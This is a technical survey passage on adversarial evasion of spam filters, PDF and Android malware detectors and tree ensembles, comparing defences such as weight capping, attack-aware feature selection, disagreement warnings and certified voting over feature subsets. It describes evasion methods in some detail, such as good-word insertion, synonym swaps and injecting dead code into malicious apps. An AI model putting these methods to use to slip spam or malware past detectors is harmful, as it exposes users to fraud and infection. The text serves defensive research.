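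On undisguised mail, the filter's payoff rose at every step except the one from 419 to 519 tests. When the spammer adapted fully to each version, the payoff was lower but still rose with the number of tests. He gained less from disguising his messages as tests were added, because more of them scored too high to be worth disguising. The new tests also caught most of the messages he had disguised for the previous version. Against the larger filters, using his old disguises left him worse off than using none, presumably because they still reduced his payoff when they no longer worked.

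Evasion gets harder partly because of how the experiment is designed. Most new tests add points to spam messages while the threshold stays at 5, so spam exceeds the threshold by a wider margin. The filter's payoff usually grew as well, which is more informative because the payoff also counts mistakes on legitimate mail.

Biggio and colleagues assumed that the spammer could change the result of any test at will, since checking this for hundreds of tests would have been very difficult. They considered this assumption entirely favourable to the spammer. But the model may also overstate the spammer's effort, since it counts every test separately even when a single edit switches off several.

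### When one forged trait is enough

The idea that every additional member makes a system harder to fool was already common in biometrics. Biggio and colleagues cite the argument that checking face, fingerprint and voice discourages impostors because they would have to forge several traits instead of one, but they point out that the argument rests on intuition. Later experiments showed that the argument does not always hold, because some systems that combined several traits accepted impostors who had forged only one.

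This can happen when a system adds up its members' scores. Suppose face and fingerprint comparisons each give a score between 0 and 1, and the system accepts anyone whose total reaches 1. An impostor with a good fake fingerprint might score 0.95 for the fingerprint and 0.1 for his own face. His total is 1.05, so the system accepts him even though his face hardly matches. Requiring at least 0.5 on each comparison would keep him out, but it would also keep out a genuine user whose cut finger scored below 0.5. If high scores on other traits can make up for a low score on a new one, adding the new trait may not give the impostor more to forge.

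### Splitting the message

A filter can also apply the OR rule to parts of a message. Jorgensen and colleagues divided each email into segments and treated it as spam if at least one segment looked like spam. They hoped to separate the advertisement from the good words the spammer had added. The method, multiple-instance learning, comes from drug research, where a molecule can take several shapes and counts as active if any of them binds to the target.

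Their filter, a form of logistic regression, estimates a spam probability pⱼ for each segment and combines the estimates as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ)

where m is the number of segments. If an advertisement has a spam probability of 0.9 and an attached passage of innocent text has 0.05, the result is 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905. The innocent text does not lower the verdict on the advertisement as long as the two are in different segments.

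They tried four ways of splitting a message. One cut it in half. Another sorted its words into spammy, neutral and good groups by how often each occurred in spam and in legitimate training mail. The other two compared the message with an average spam message and an average legitimate one, and derived two artificial segments from the comparison.

The researchers divided 36,674 emails from TREC 2006, in chronological order, into eleven sets. They trained each filter on one set, using 500 words as features, and tested it on the next. The simulated spammer listed 1,000 words that were much more common in legitimate mail than in spam and added up to 500 of them to half of the spam messages. The spammer did not know which words the filter used, and only about a tenth of the added words were among its features. The researchers set each filter so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam.

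| Filter | Spam caught, no words added | Spam caught, 500 good words added to half of the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Segments by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| First comparison method (projection) | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Second comparison method (subtraction) | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

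Only half of the spam had good words added, so a filter that still caught about 50% was missing nearly all of the altered messages. Splitting by type of word worked far better than the other methods because the added words went into the good segment and left the spammy one unchanged. Before the attack, however, it caught slightly less spam than the ordinary filters. When Jorgensen and colleagues discarded the neutral and good segments, the attack had no effect, but the loss in detection was much larger, and the filter never caught more than 75.7% of the spam.

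Splitting a message in half protects against a block of good words at one end, but a spammer can mix the words into the advertisement instead. Jorgensen and colleagues simulated this by inserting three good words before and after every six words of the message, up to a total of 500. The filter that split messages in half then caught 50.6% of spam, compared with 67.3% when the same number of words stood at the end. A long enough block at the end also extends into both halves, which is probably why this filter began to fail noticeably once the spammer added more than 50 words.

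Mixing has no effect on the other three methods because they ignore word order. A spammer trying to beat the split by type of word would do better to misspell the spammy words, which removes them from the segment that is supposed to identify the message as spam. Jorgensen and colleagues left bad-word obfuscation out of their experiments, so the best result in the table is against an attack that this split is particularly well suited to stop.

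Jorgensen and colleagues tested a stronger form of good-word insertion, in which the spammer knew the training messages and the selected features and added every good word among those features to all of his spam. Ordinary logistic regression then caught 5.7% of the spam. The filter that split messages by type of word still caught 74.3%, but nearly a quarter of the messages it blocked were legitimate. The researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

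### Blocking whatever does not look legitimate

An ordinary filter learns a boundary between the spam and the legitimate mail in its training collection. It may accept messages that resemble neither because they fall on the legitimate side of that boundary. A one-class classifier instead learns what one kind of mail looks like and rejects everything else. This gives a spammer fewer ways to disguise spam, but the classifier is less accurate on unaltered mail because it learns nothing from the other kind.

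*One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2015) combines two-class and one-class classification. Its ensemble contains an ordinary support vector machine, a one-class classifier trained on legitimate mail, and a one-class classifier trained on spam. A fourth classifier, trained only on the scores these three give to legitimate mail, checks whether a new message's combination of scores is normal for such mail. The spammer has to produce a normal combination to get a message through, so a very low spam score from one member does not necessarily make up for odd scores from the others.

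Tests of the design used the first 5,000 emails of TREC 2007, with 500 words as features, and considered two attackers. One knew every detail of the ensemble. The other knew the features and learning algorithms but not the training messages, so he trained a surrogate model on 500 messages of his own, labelled by the real filter. Both built their attacks against the whole ensemble, which is a harder test than replaying attacks designed for an ordinary filter.

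Without an attack, the ensemble was about as accurate as the support vector machine alone when up to 1% of legitimate mail was blocked, while the one-class classifiers did very badly. As either attacker changed more words, the ensemble's performance declined more slowly than the support vector machine's. On malicious PDF files, the ensemble again held up much better under attack, but it was slightly less accurate than the support vector machine without one.

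The attackers changed one word at a time, trying the words to which the score was most sensitive and keeping the most damaging change. Because the ensemble is not linear, a better sequence of changes may exist, so the comparison may overstate the ensemble's robustness. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2020), in *Improving the security of image manipulation detection through one-and-a-half-class multiple classification*, later adapted the design to detect manipulated images, also to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the system.

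### Disagreement as a warning

An OR combination blocks a message on a single member's vote. A less drastic option is to treat substantial disagreement within the ensemble as a sign that its verdict is unreliable. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, tried this on malware detectors, mainly PDFrate, a random forest that examines PDF files. A file is classed as malicious if at least 75% of the trees vote that it is, and as benign if at most 25% do. Anything in between is "uncertain" and goes to a slower or more resource-intensive check. A spam filter could quarantine such messages, although someone would have to look through the quarantine, as with a spam folder.

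On 100,000 files from a real network, including 273 malicious ones, one version of PDFrate returned an uncertain verdict for 1.6% of the benign files. Another version, trained on a larger collection, did so for under 0.5%.

Smutz and Stavrou used attacks from two earlier studies. In one, the attacker added decoy elements to malicious files so that they resembled benign ones. When he knew only PDFrate's features, 2% of his files got a benign verdict. This rose to 7% when he also knew the learning algorithm, 10% when he knew the features and training files but not the algorithm, and 33% when he knew all three. An ordinary majority vote would have passed 95% of the files in that last case, but most of them got an uncertain verdict instead.

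The attacker in the other study hid malicious content inside benign files and changed as little else as possible. The version of PDFrate trained on the smaller collection classified 67% of these files as benign. The most successful variant placed a complete malicious PDF inside a compressed part of a benign one. PDFrate did not examine that part, so none of its trees received evidence of the hidden PDF that could make their votes differ.

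Smutz and Stavrou compared bagging with random subsets of features by testing ensembles of 100 support vector machines against an attack aimed at a single support vector machine. In the bagged ensembles, the members agreed in accepting all 200 attack files, because they all used the same features and the same disguise worked against each of them. When each member used a random 10% of the features, the ensemble flagged 191 of the files as uncertain or malicious.

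The results depended heavily on the size of the subsets. With 12.5% of the features per member, the ensemble flagged only 6 of the 200 attack files. With 5%, it flagged 199 but correctly classified just 2 of 100 benign files. An operator would have to find a workable size in the narrow range between these without knowing which attack to expect.

None of these attackers tried to avoid an uncertain verdict. An attacker who knew about the warning could keep changing his file until fewer than 25% of the trees voted against it, instead of stopping when he had won over half of them. This would take more changes, but it may well be possible. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, developed a method for finding the smallest change needed to evade a forest, and found random forests extremely susceptible to evasion on a digit-recognition task.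 They did not test the disagreement warning, but their result is a reason to doubt that its strength can be judged from attacks that were not designed to avoid it.

### Drawing members at random

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, trained ten classifiers on different subsets of the features. They chose the features by how much an existing classifier relied on them and how well it tolerated small random changes in them. They also added noise to the training data. For each incoming case, the system draws about a third of the classifiers at random and adds up their probabilities. An attacker therefore only has to lower the total for the members drawn, rather than get past every member.

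The attacker knew nothing about the system's internals. He could submit as many cases as he liked but saw only the verdicts. Starting from a malicious case, he searched in different directions for the smallest change that would make the system call it harmless. He succeeded every time against a single support vector machine and in 32.5% of cases against the full ensemble, which was also slightly more accurate on unaltered data.

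Random selection contributed little to this improvement. When only random selection was removed, the attack succeeded in 35.6% of cases. Removing the feature selection had a much larger effect, raising the success rate to 51.5%.

Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues used 600 artificial data points with ten numerical features in their experiment, which they acknowledge may not reflect real applications. They did not compare their system with other defences. Their attacker's search relied on consistent verdicts, which a randomized system does not give. A more patient attacker could submit each case several times and use the most common verdict, though this would take more queries.

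## Attacks that go beyond the original tests

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in use and designs the attack to defeat it. A test without an adaptive attack may show only that the defence stops tricks designed for a different system. Smutz and Stavrou's disagreement warning, for example, was tested against attackers who did not try to avoid an uncertain verdict.

The worst-case attack of 2010 already met this standard for linear filters, because it used the defended filter's own weights. But it did not show whether the number of changed features is a good measure of an attacker's work. A spammer can swap a word for a synonym, or paste in a paragraph that changes fifty features at once. A spammer who cannot see the weights may also have to work from a surrogate filter. The early tests did not even establish the smallest number of changes needed to evade forests and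 other non-linear ensembles.

### Comparing evenness with hardness of evasion

Biggio and colleagues had found a fairly clear link between weight evenness and resistance to attack, with some exceptions. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016) tested this link on many more filters, training 200 linear classifiers on 200 messages each. For each classifier, they calculated weight evenness (E) and hardness of evasion, the average minimum number of words a spammer would have to change. The Pearson correlation between the two was almost zero, meaning they had almost no linear relationship.

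The researchers found this surprising because it contradicted the intuition behind both Kolcz and Teo's work and the 2010 study, which two of them, Biggio and Roli, had helped write. They suggest this may be because E depends only on the weights, not on the messages. Two filters could have the same list of weights but assign them to different words, so that the largest positive weights belong to words that appear in most spam in one filter and in almost no spam in the other. E is the same for both, but a spammer facing the second filter will rarely have any words with large positive weights to remove.

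Flattening a filter's weights may still help, despite this result. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much E varied among the 200 classifiers. If they trained all of them in the same way, the differences in E may have been small and largely accidental, which would tend to hide any correlation. Demontis and colleagues deliberately varied the evenness by changing the penalty, and the filter with a penalty on its largest weight held up best. It would still be a mistake to choose between two similar filters by comparing E. Calculating a linear filter's hardness of evasion directly takes little more than sorting the weights and going through a sample of spam.

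### Choosing words with the attacker in mind

Designers often shorten a filter's vocabulary to save computation, and this may barely reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. But Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including the 2010 study, that found a shorter vocabulary can make the filter easier to evade.

For example, suppose a spam message contains twenty spammy words that weigh 0.5 each, and the threshold is 5. The message scores 10, so the spammer has to delete eleven words to get below the threshold. If the designer keeps only four of those words and training gives each a weight of 2.5, the weights are still perfectly even and the message still scores 10, but the spammer has to delete only three words.

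Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed selecting the set of words that maximizes

G + λS

where G is the accuracy on unaltered mail, S is the hardness of evasion, and λ sets how much resistance to attack counts. Their algorithm starts with no words. At each step it tries out every remaining word, trains a filter with it, simulates the attack, and keeps the word that gives the highest total. Ordinary selection does the same without S.

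A comparison of the two methods on TREC 2007 mail started from 500 words and used a support vector machine with 2,500 training messages. Each filter was set to block 1% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, the two methods caught similar shares of the spam, with no statistically significant differences. When a full-knowledge attacker changed up to 20 words per message, the filters with attack-aware vocabularies always caught significantly more. Both methods used the same learning algorithm, so the improvement came from the choice of words.

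The drawback is the amount of computation. Selecting 100 of 500 words in this way means testing 45,050 sets of words, and the five-fold cross-validation in the experiment requires training five filters for each set. The designer has to do this only once for each version of the filter, but a vocabulary of 200,000 words would be far too large for this method.

The same experiment included a spammer who could not see the filter. He trained a surrogate filter on 500 messages and disguised his spam to get the lowest possible score from it. If he knew which words the real filter used as features, he could get past it almost every time by changing up to 20 words. The attack-aware vocabularies again did better than the ordinary ones.

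In the 2010 experiments, an attacker with a scrambled ranking of the words needed more than 60 changes to do serious damage. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2010 filters used 20,000 words and the researchers measured success differently. But they suggest that an attacker with a scrambled ranking knows less than a spammer with a few hundred messages of his own would.

A test on malicious PDF files shows that the best features depend on what the attacker can do. The attacker in this test could add up to 50 keywords to a file but could not remove any. Attack-aware feature selection mostly kept keywords that are more frequent in malicious files, since the attacker could not lower those counts. It beat ordinary feature selection in most comparisons, although some of the differences were not statistically significant.

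### Swapping a word for an equivalent

A spammer can avoid the word "money" by writing "cash" without weakening the offer. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) introduced the term "feature cross-substitution" for attacks that replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose. The term also covers small spelling changes, such as "claerance" for "clearance".

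Lowd and Meek's model penalises the attacker for each change and counts such a swap as two changes, one deletion and one insertion. Li and Vorobeychik instead assign each word a class of equivalents, and their formula adds no penalty for a swap within the class. On a public collection of email from the energy company Enron, their simulated spammer incurred a much smaller penalty under this model, and the penalty fell further as they made the classes larger.

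Filters with few features are especially vulnerable to these swaps. Suppose a filter gives "money" a weight of 4 and leaves out "cash", perhaps because "cash" is rarer or adds little information once "money" is included. Replacing "money" with "cash" then lowers the score by 4. If the filter also gave "cash" a weight of 3.5, the same swap would lower the score by only 0.5.

Li and Vorobeychik varied the number of features in four kinds of classifier: naive Bayes, a neural network, and linear and non-linear support vector machines. They used between 5 and 1,000 words on the Enron mail, and also tested a second email collection and a set of internet advertisements. Without an attack, the error usually stopped falling beyond a certain number of features. Under attack, the best number of features tended to be higher, and larger classes of equivalents could make the increase in error larger. When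 much of the test data was malicious, evasion could account for most of the errors.

A designer who spreads weight therefore has to consider which words receive it. Two hundred evenly weighted words offer little protection if the spammer has a substitute for each that is not on the filter's word list. He still has to change as many words as before, but the changes are easy and leave the advertisement intact. Giving weight to the synonyms as well prevents this when the substitutes are ordinary words, but not when they are misspellings, because a spammer can always invent one that no training message contains.

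Li and Vorobeychik tried merging each class of words into a single feature, so that the filter records only whether a message contains any word in the class. This can help because the spammer then has to avoid every word in the class. But it also leaves fewer features, each possibly with a larger weight, which seems to go against the advice to spread weight. On the Enron mail, the merged features often did significantly better than two earlier methods that modelled the spammer as a player in a game, but they did relatively poorly on the second email collection.

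The other defence trains a linear filter against simulated spammers who can swap words. It penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which normally leads to a filter with few words. But the filter used more words as the simulated spammers' query budget (the number of test messages they could send) increased. This supports the case for a broader vocabulary, since the penalty did not favour one. The filter also made far fewer errors under attack than any of the comparison methods on all three collections.

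But in the main comparisons, those spammers were limited to 5 or 10 queries, whereas Lowd and Meek's probing attacks used thousands of test messages. The simulated spammers in training also searched for disguises in much the same way as those in the test. A spammer who made more queries or used a different method might have had more success.

### Sec-SVM and attacks on real programs

Researchers have tested evenly spread weights more demandingly on Android malware, where they have attacked real programs as well as lists of features. Drebin detects malicious apps using a linear support vector machine with yes/no features, which include the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Sec-SVM is a version of Drebin with a cap on each weight.

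Demontis, Melis and colleagues first tested Sec-SVM by changing features directly, as in the spam experiments, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). They used about 121,000 harmless and 5,600 malicious apps, with 10,000 features. They compared Sec-SVM with the standard detector and an averaged ensemble of 50 support vector machines, each trained on a random 80% of the training apps and a random half of the features.

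Before any attack, the ensemble was the most accurate, catching more than 96% of malicious apps while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Sec-SVM was slightly less accurate than the standard detector. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the standard detector, 1 in the ensemble and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector needed to change only two features per app to cut the standard detector's detection rate to 60%, but fifteen to do the same to Sec-SVM, which caps the weights directly. In this comparison, capping the weights also protected the detector better than averaging classifiers in an ensemble did.

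The attacker's choice of features suggests why. He added a request for permission to use stored login credentials to 66% of the malicious apps when attacking the standard detector, 68% when attacking the ensemble, and almost none when attacking Sec-SVM. Averaging had reduced the largest weight by more than half but left some of the same weak points in place.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, then tested whether the extra changes would hinder an attacker who modifies real apps. Their attack copied code from harmless apps into parts of malicious apps where it would never run, so the malicious behaviour stayed the same. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The researchers trained both detectors on recent apps and attacked only the malicious apps each one had caught.

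| | Standard detector | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious test apps caught before the attack | 5,330 of 5,952 (90%) | 4,108 of 5,952 (69%) |
| Attempts that produced an altered app, aiming just past the threshold | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Attempts that produced an altered app, aiming well past the threshold | 85% | 73.3% |
| Altered apps that evaded the detector | 100% | 100% |

Every altered app the attack produced evaded its target detector. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failed attempts to bugs in the program-analysis tool they used rather than to a fundamental limit of the attack. Even if we count those failures as successes for the defence, Sec-SVM stopped only about 9 to 12 more attempts per hundred than the standard detector.

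Sec-SVM did force the attacker to change more features, over 50 per app on average. For a rough comparison, *Android HIV* (2018) reports that 99% of malicious apps evaded the standard Drebin detector after an average of 3.5 added features, when the attacker knew the detector's features and training data and could query it. The attacks and apps differed, so the ratio of the two figures does not measure the effect of Sec-SVM.

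Adding the extra features takes the attacker little effort, because one piece of copied code brings many of them at once. Pierazzi and colleagues compared the altered apps on general statistics where an unusual value might arouse suspicion. Apps altered to beat Sec-SVM scored slightly higher on each than apps altered to beat the standard detector, but most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The researchers concluded that measuring protection by the number of changed features had overestimated it.

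The table also shows that Sec-SVM caught far fewer malicious apps than the other detector before the attack. Part of this gap may come from the thresholds, since the researchers did not set them so both detectors flagged the same share of harmless apps. They also trained their own version of Sec-SVM and checked it with Sec-SVM's original designers, but they report minor difficulties in getting the training to converge.

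Copying legitimate text into an email is easier still, because an email does not have to keep working as a program. One pasted paragraph can supply dozens of good words. But readers may notice irrelevant text in an advertisement, whereas an attacker can hide unused code from an app's users.

One way to make additions useless is to use a monotonic classifier, in which an added feature can only raise the score. A linear spam filter with no negative weights would be monotonic, so inserting good words would not affect it. Pierazzi and colleagues mention a monotonic classifier for Windows malware that had many false alarms and an average loss of 13% in detection. Jorgensen and colleagues had a similar problem earlier when they discarded the neutral and good parts of messages.

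### When the attacker cannot see the weights

*DroidBreaker* (2026) includes an experiment in which attackers could only submit apps and observe the results. With 30 queries per app, an earlier attack called AdvDroidZero evaded the standard Drebin detector in 82% of cases and Sec-SVM in 88%. On a second collection of apps, the rates were 27% for Drebin and 31% for Sec-SVM. The test used 100 apps, so these small differences may be due to chance, but Sec-SVM showed no sign of an advantage.

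This fits the earlier argument that even weights matter most when the attacker knows the ranking of the features. An attacker who tries whole pieces of code does not target the largest weights one by one, so a lower cap on each weight may not hinder him much. The large difference between the two collections also shows how much a success rate depends on the test data.

Many of the altered apps would not have worked. *DroidBreaker* estimates that the first pair of success rates falls to 47% and 50%, and the second to 15% and 18%, if one counts only working apps. Its own attack kept 92% of the altered apps working, compared with 56% for AdvDroidZero. A low success rate against a detector may therefore be due to a poorly designed attack, which later attackers can improve.

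Training against simulated attacks has a related weakness. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) compares two ways of retraining a support vector machine that uses Drebin's features. Retraining on real altered apps gave an evasion robustness of 88% to 92%, depending on the attack. Retraining on attacks that changed only the lists of features did not make the detector robust to the real apps, and in one case lowered robustness by 2%. The simulated changes evidently did not resemble those the real attacks produced.

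The minimax filters of Globerson and Roweis also learned from simulated changes to features. The risk is probably smaller for word filters, because a deleted feature corresponds closely to a misspelled word. It would be greater for SpamAssassin's tests, since one edit may affect several of them.

### Exact attacks on tree ensembles

A forest of decision trees has no list of weights for an attacker to sort. Whether a change matters depends on the path the message takes through each tree, and therefore on the attacker's other changes. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding even one input that a tree ensemble classifies as the attacker wants is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

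The proof offers defenders limited reassurance because it concerns the hardest possible ensembles. For ensembles produced by ordinary training, the search was usually manageable. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, in which all conditions are linear and some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each question in a tree becomes an unknown that is 0 or 1, and further conditions ensure that the answers follow exactly one path through each tree. A standard solver then finds the smallest change that reverses the verdict.

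They tested the method on seven models trained to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6, including a random forest and an ensemble of boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The two tree ensembles misclassified 0.20% and 0.25% of the test images, compared with 1.5% for the linear models. Yet on 100 images that every model had classified correctly, the tree ensembles were the easiest to evade by every measure of how much an image had to change. Having many trees, or a random selection of features for each, did not by itself make evasion hard.

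Another model was an ensemble of linear classifiers, with thirty for each digit. It used the highest score in each group, which is closer to the OR rule than to averaging. It was about as hard to evade as a neural network, and harder than the tree ensembles. Among the single linear models, the one with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights was much easier to evade than the one with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to the large weights it placed on a few pixels, a weakness that spreading the weight should reduce.

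The comparison is biased because the researchers could calculate exact results only for the trees and the linear models. They had to use approximate searches for the neural network and the non-linear support vector machine, which came out as the hardest to evade, and these searches may have missed smaller changes that would have worked.

They then trained boosted trees on attacked images. Before adding each new tree, they copied every training image, changed up to 28 of its 784 pixels to mislead the current ensemble as much as they could, and added the altered copies to the training set. After 1,000 rounds, the new ensemble was harder to evade with changes to a few pixels than any other model in the comparison, and its error on unaltered images was only 0.20%. However, the solver could no longer find the smallest change that would evade the ensemble, even after a day, so the reported figures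 are the best it found in an hour and the true minimum may be smaller.

The hardened ensemble had also become more sensitive to other kinds of change, such as small adjustments to many pixels. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), which treats the same exact attack as the strongest available to an attacker with full knowledge, cites this side effect. The side effect matters for images because a pixel can become slightly darker, whereas a yes/no word feature can only change completely. When features are yes/no, as Kantchelian and colleagues point out, the usual measures of total change all amount to counting changed features. A spam filter might therefore get the benefit of this training without the side effect, although they did not test one.

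Results on images apply only partly to word filters. Tiny adjustments of brightness defeat a forest, but a list of words has no equivalent to such small adjustments. Changing a few pixels is closer to the spammer's problem, but the number of changes needed depends on how much the features overlap, and a short advertisement may contain only a few telling words.

The exact method would be a useful check on the forests that researchers designed for security. For instance, Yang and Chen's average of 8.9 changes is only an upper estimate of what a better-informed attacker would need. The method can also include rules about which features may occur together, so an evaluation of SpamAssassin could include the rule that a message matches only one of the nine tests that report the word filter's output.

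### Which gains survived

The gain that held up best came from capping or penalizing the largest weight, which forces an attacker to change more features. Sec-SVM increased that number both in the original experiment and when attackers altered real apps. Attack-aware word selection also kept its advantage against both an attacker with full knowledge and one with a surrogate classifier, though only in its designers' own tests. The hardened boosted trees kept theirs against attacks that change only a few pixels, although a longer search might find smaller changes that work.

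Other gains looked smaller once researchers considered how much effort the changes took. Fifty extra features take little effort to add if copied code supplies many of them at once, and evenly weighted words hinder an attacker less if each has a substitute that the filter does not list. The averaged ensemble of support vector machines reduced the Android detector's largest weight less than a direct cap did, and it gave less protection.

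Sec-SVM lost its ability to stop a determined attacker. Every working disguise that Pierazzi and colleagues produced evaded it, and attackers who could only send queries found it no harder to evade than the standard detector. The existing tests of the randomized forests and the disagreement warning are too weak to show whether those defences work.

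## Provable guarantees from voting over subsets of words

A simulated attack can show that a certain number of changes is enough to evade a filter, but a better attacker may need fewer. A certificate is a proof that changing up to a stated number of features cannot alter the filter's verdict on a given message, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

For a linear filter, or an average of linear filters, finding the smallest successful attack also certifies the verdict. If a spammer needs six changes, the verdict is safe against any five. This calculation does not work for neural networks, whose features interact, and the exact search for tree ensembles can be too slow. From 2019, researchers found a way to certify almost any classifier by letting it vote on many random subsets of the features, which is the random subspace method with a proof added.

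### Counting the subsets that a change can reach

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) developed the method for images, but it applies equally to words. A single classifier votes on the same message many times, and the majority vote determines the label. Each vote uses only k of the d features, chosen at random. A special value replaces the rest, to distinguish hidden words from absent ones. The classifier is also trained on messages with most features hidden.

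Suppose a spammer changes r features. Whenever a subset contains none of them, the classifier sees exactly what it saw before and casts the same vote. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, then C(d − r, k) of the C(d, k) possible subsets avoid all the changed features. The spammer can therefore influence at most a share

D = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

of the votes. Even if he flips every one of them, a spam verdict stands as long as more than 0.5 + D of the subsets voted spam before the attack.

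With 100 features, subsets of 10 and three changed features, the share of subsets that contain none of the changed features is (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98), or about 0.73. D, the share that contain at least one, is therefore about 0.27, so the guarantee requires about 77% of the votes. If 80% of the subsets vote spam, nearly 53% still do after the worst three changes.

There are more than 10¹³ such subsets, so the filter has to estimate the share of spam votes from a sample. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 random subsets to find the leading verdict and another 10,000 to calculate a lower limit on its share with 95% confidence. A larger sample raises the lower limit for the same observed share. If 800 of 1,000 subsets vote spam, the limit is about 78%, just enough to certify three changes, but if 80 of 100 do, it is only about 72%.

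The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier, but its guarantee is pessimistic because a real attacker will rarely flip every vote he can influence. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Levine and Feizi gave the classifier 45 pixels at a time. For more than half of the test images, they could certify the correct verdict against any change of up to 8 pixels. An actual attack, using only the classifier's output, had to change a median of 31 pixels. The minimum number of pixels an attacker must change in a typical image lies between these two figures.

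Accuracy was 96.7%, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network. Showing the classifier 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.8% but lowered the median certificate to 4 pixels, because each changed pixel then appeared in more subsets. Showing it only 20 pixels lowered accuracy to 90.3% and the median certificate to 3 pixels, because too many votes were wrong. Accuracy fell further on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, to 78% from an unprotected network's 93%, with a median certificate of 7 pixels.

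### Why the older subsets were too large

Biggio and colleagues gave each ensemble member 30%, 50% or 80% of the features. The table shows Levine and Feizi's bound for these sizes and some smaller ones, assuming a large vocabulary.

| Share of features in each subset | Spam votes needed to certify one change | Spam votes needed to certify three changes | Most changes that a unanimous vote can certify |
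|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | impossible | impossible | 0 |
| 50% | impossible | impossible | 0 |
| 30% | 80% | impossible | 1 |
| 10% | 60% | 77% | 6 |
| 5% | 55% | 64% | 13 |
| 1% | 51% | 53% | 68 |

If each subset contains half the features, a single changed word appears in half of the subsets. The predicted label would then need more than 100% of the votes, so the bound cannot certify any changes. With 30% of the features in each subset, the bound can certify one change but not two, because two changed words can appear in 51% of the subsets.

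This arithmetic applies to votes, but the older ensembles averaged scores. A large change in one member's score can shift the average on its own, so counting the affected members proves nothing about the result. The older ensembles also had at most 20 members, with fixed subsets that a full-knowledge attacker would know. The bound is therefore not evidence for or against the small gains measured in 2010, but it does show that switching those ensembles to voting would not have given them a useful guarantee of this kind.

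Much smaller subsets work poorly for short messages. If each subset has 10% of the vocabulary, about 66% of the subsets contain none of the four words in "Cheap pills, order now". For those subsets, the classifier's only information is that some other words are absent. It must label such nearly blank messages spam for the advertisement to get a majority of spam votes, and a certificate requires extra votes beyond that. But then it will also block short legitimate messages. A message with a hundred different words is easier to classify, because a subset contains ten of them on average.

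### Giving each word to only one member

Random subsets overlap, so one changed word can affect many votes, which is why Yang and Chen's bound for random forests was weak. An ensemble can avoid this by assigning each feature to only one member. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) applied this idea to decision trees. To protect against b changed features, the method trains 2b + 1 trees on separate groups of features, so the attacker can affect at most b of them.

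*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) extended this to any kind of classifier, under the name feature partition aggregation. An ℓ₀ attack is measured by the number of features it changes. Each vote that an attacker flips narrows the gap between the vote counts for the two verdicts by two, so the certified number of changes is half the gap, rounded down.

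If 21 members vote 18 to 3 for spam, the gap is 15 and the certificate covers seven changes. At worst, seven changes leave a vote of 11 to 10 for spam, and an eighth could reverse the result. Under an OR combination, the spammer would have to flip all 18 spam votes, but the filter would also block more legitimate mail.

Random subsets can certify more changes than the partition. Each member here has about 5% of the features. If random subsets of that size also voted 86% for spam, Levine and Feizi's bound would certify nine changes, because several changed features sometimes fall into the same subset and do less damage. The partition's practical advantages are that it needs only 21 model runs, has no sampling error, and lets each member specialize in its own features.

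Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with an improved version of randomized ablation on two image collections and two tables of data. The table tasks were to predict a temperature to within 3°C from 128 features and a house price to within 15% from 352 features.

| Data | Randomized ablation: median certificate and accuracy | Partition with the same certificate: accuracy | Partition with its largest certificate: median and accuracy |
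|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 pixels, 64.7% | 75.0% | 13 pixels, 62.4% |
| MNIST | 10 pixels, 93.1% | 96.1% | 12 pixels, 87.2% |
| Temperatures | 1 feature, 75.2% | 85.3% | 4 features, 76.1% |
| House prices | 1 feature, 67.2% | 84.6% | 3 features, 65.5% |

For the same number of certified changes, the partition was more accurate on all four datasets. However, certifying changes to three features instead of one lowered accuracy on house prices by 19 percentage points, because the ensemble had more members and each had less information.

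The results on images also depended on a second round of voting between the two leading classes. A spam filter has only two classes, so a second round adds nothing. With a single round, the median certificates were 11 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST. The MNIST figure was one pixel lower than for randomized ablation. On the tabular data, the partition could use boosted trees, which usually work well on such data, while randomized ablation had to use linear models. The partition still did better when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted it to linear models too.

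The difference in speed was much larger. Randomized ablation ran its classifier up to 100,000 times to certify one prediction and took between 0.3 and 5.4 seconds. The partition needed one run per ensemble member, at most 115 runs in total, and never took more than about 7 milliseconds.

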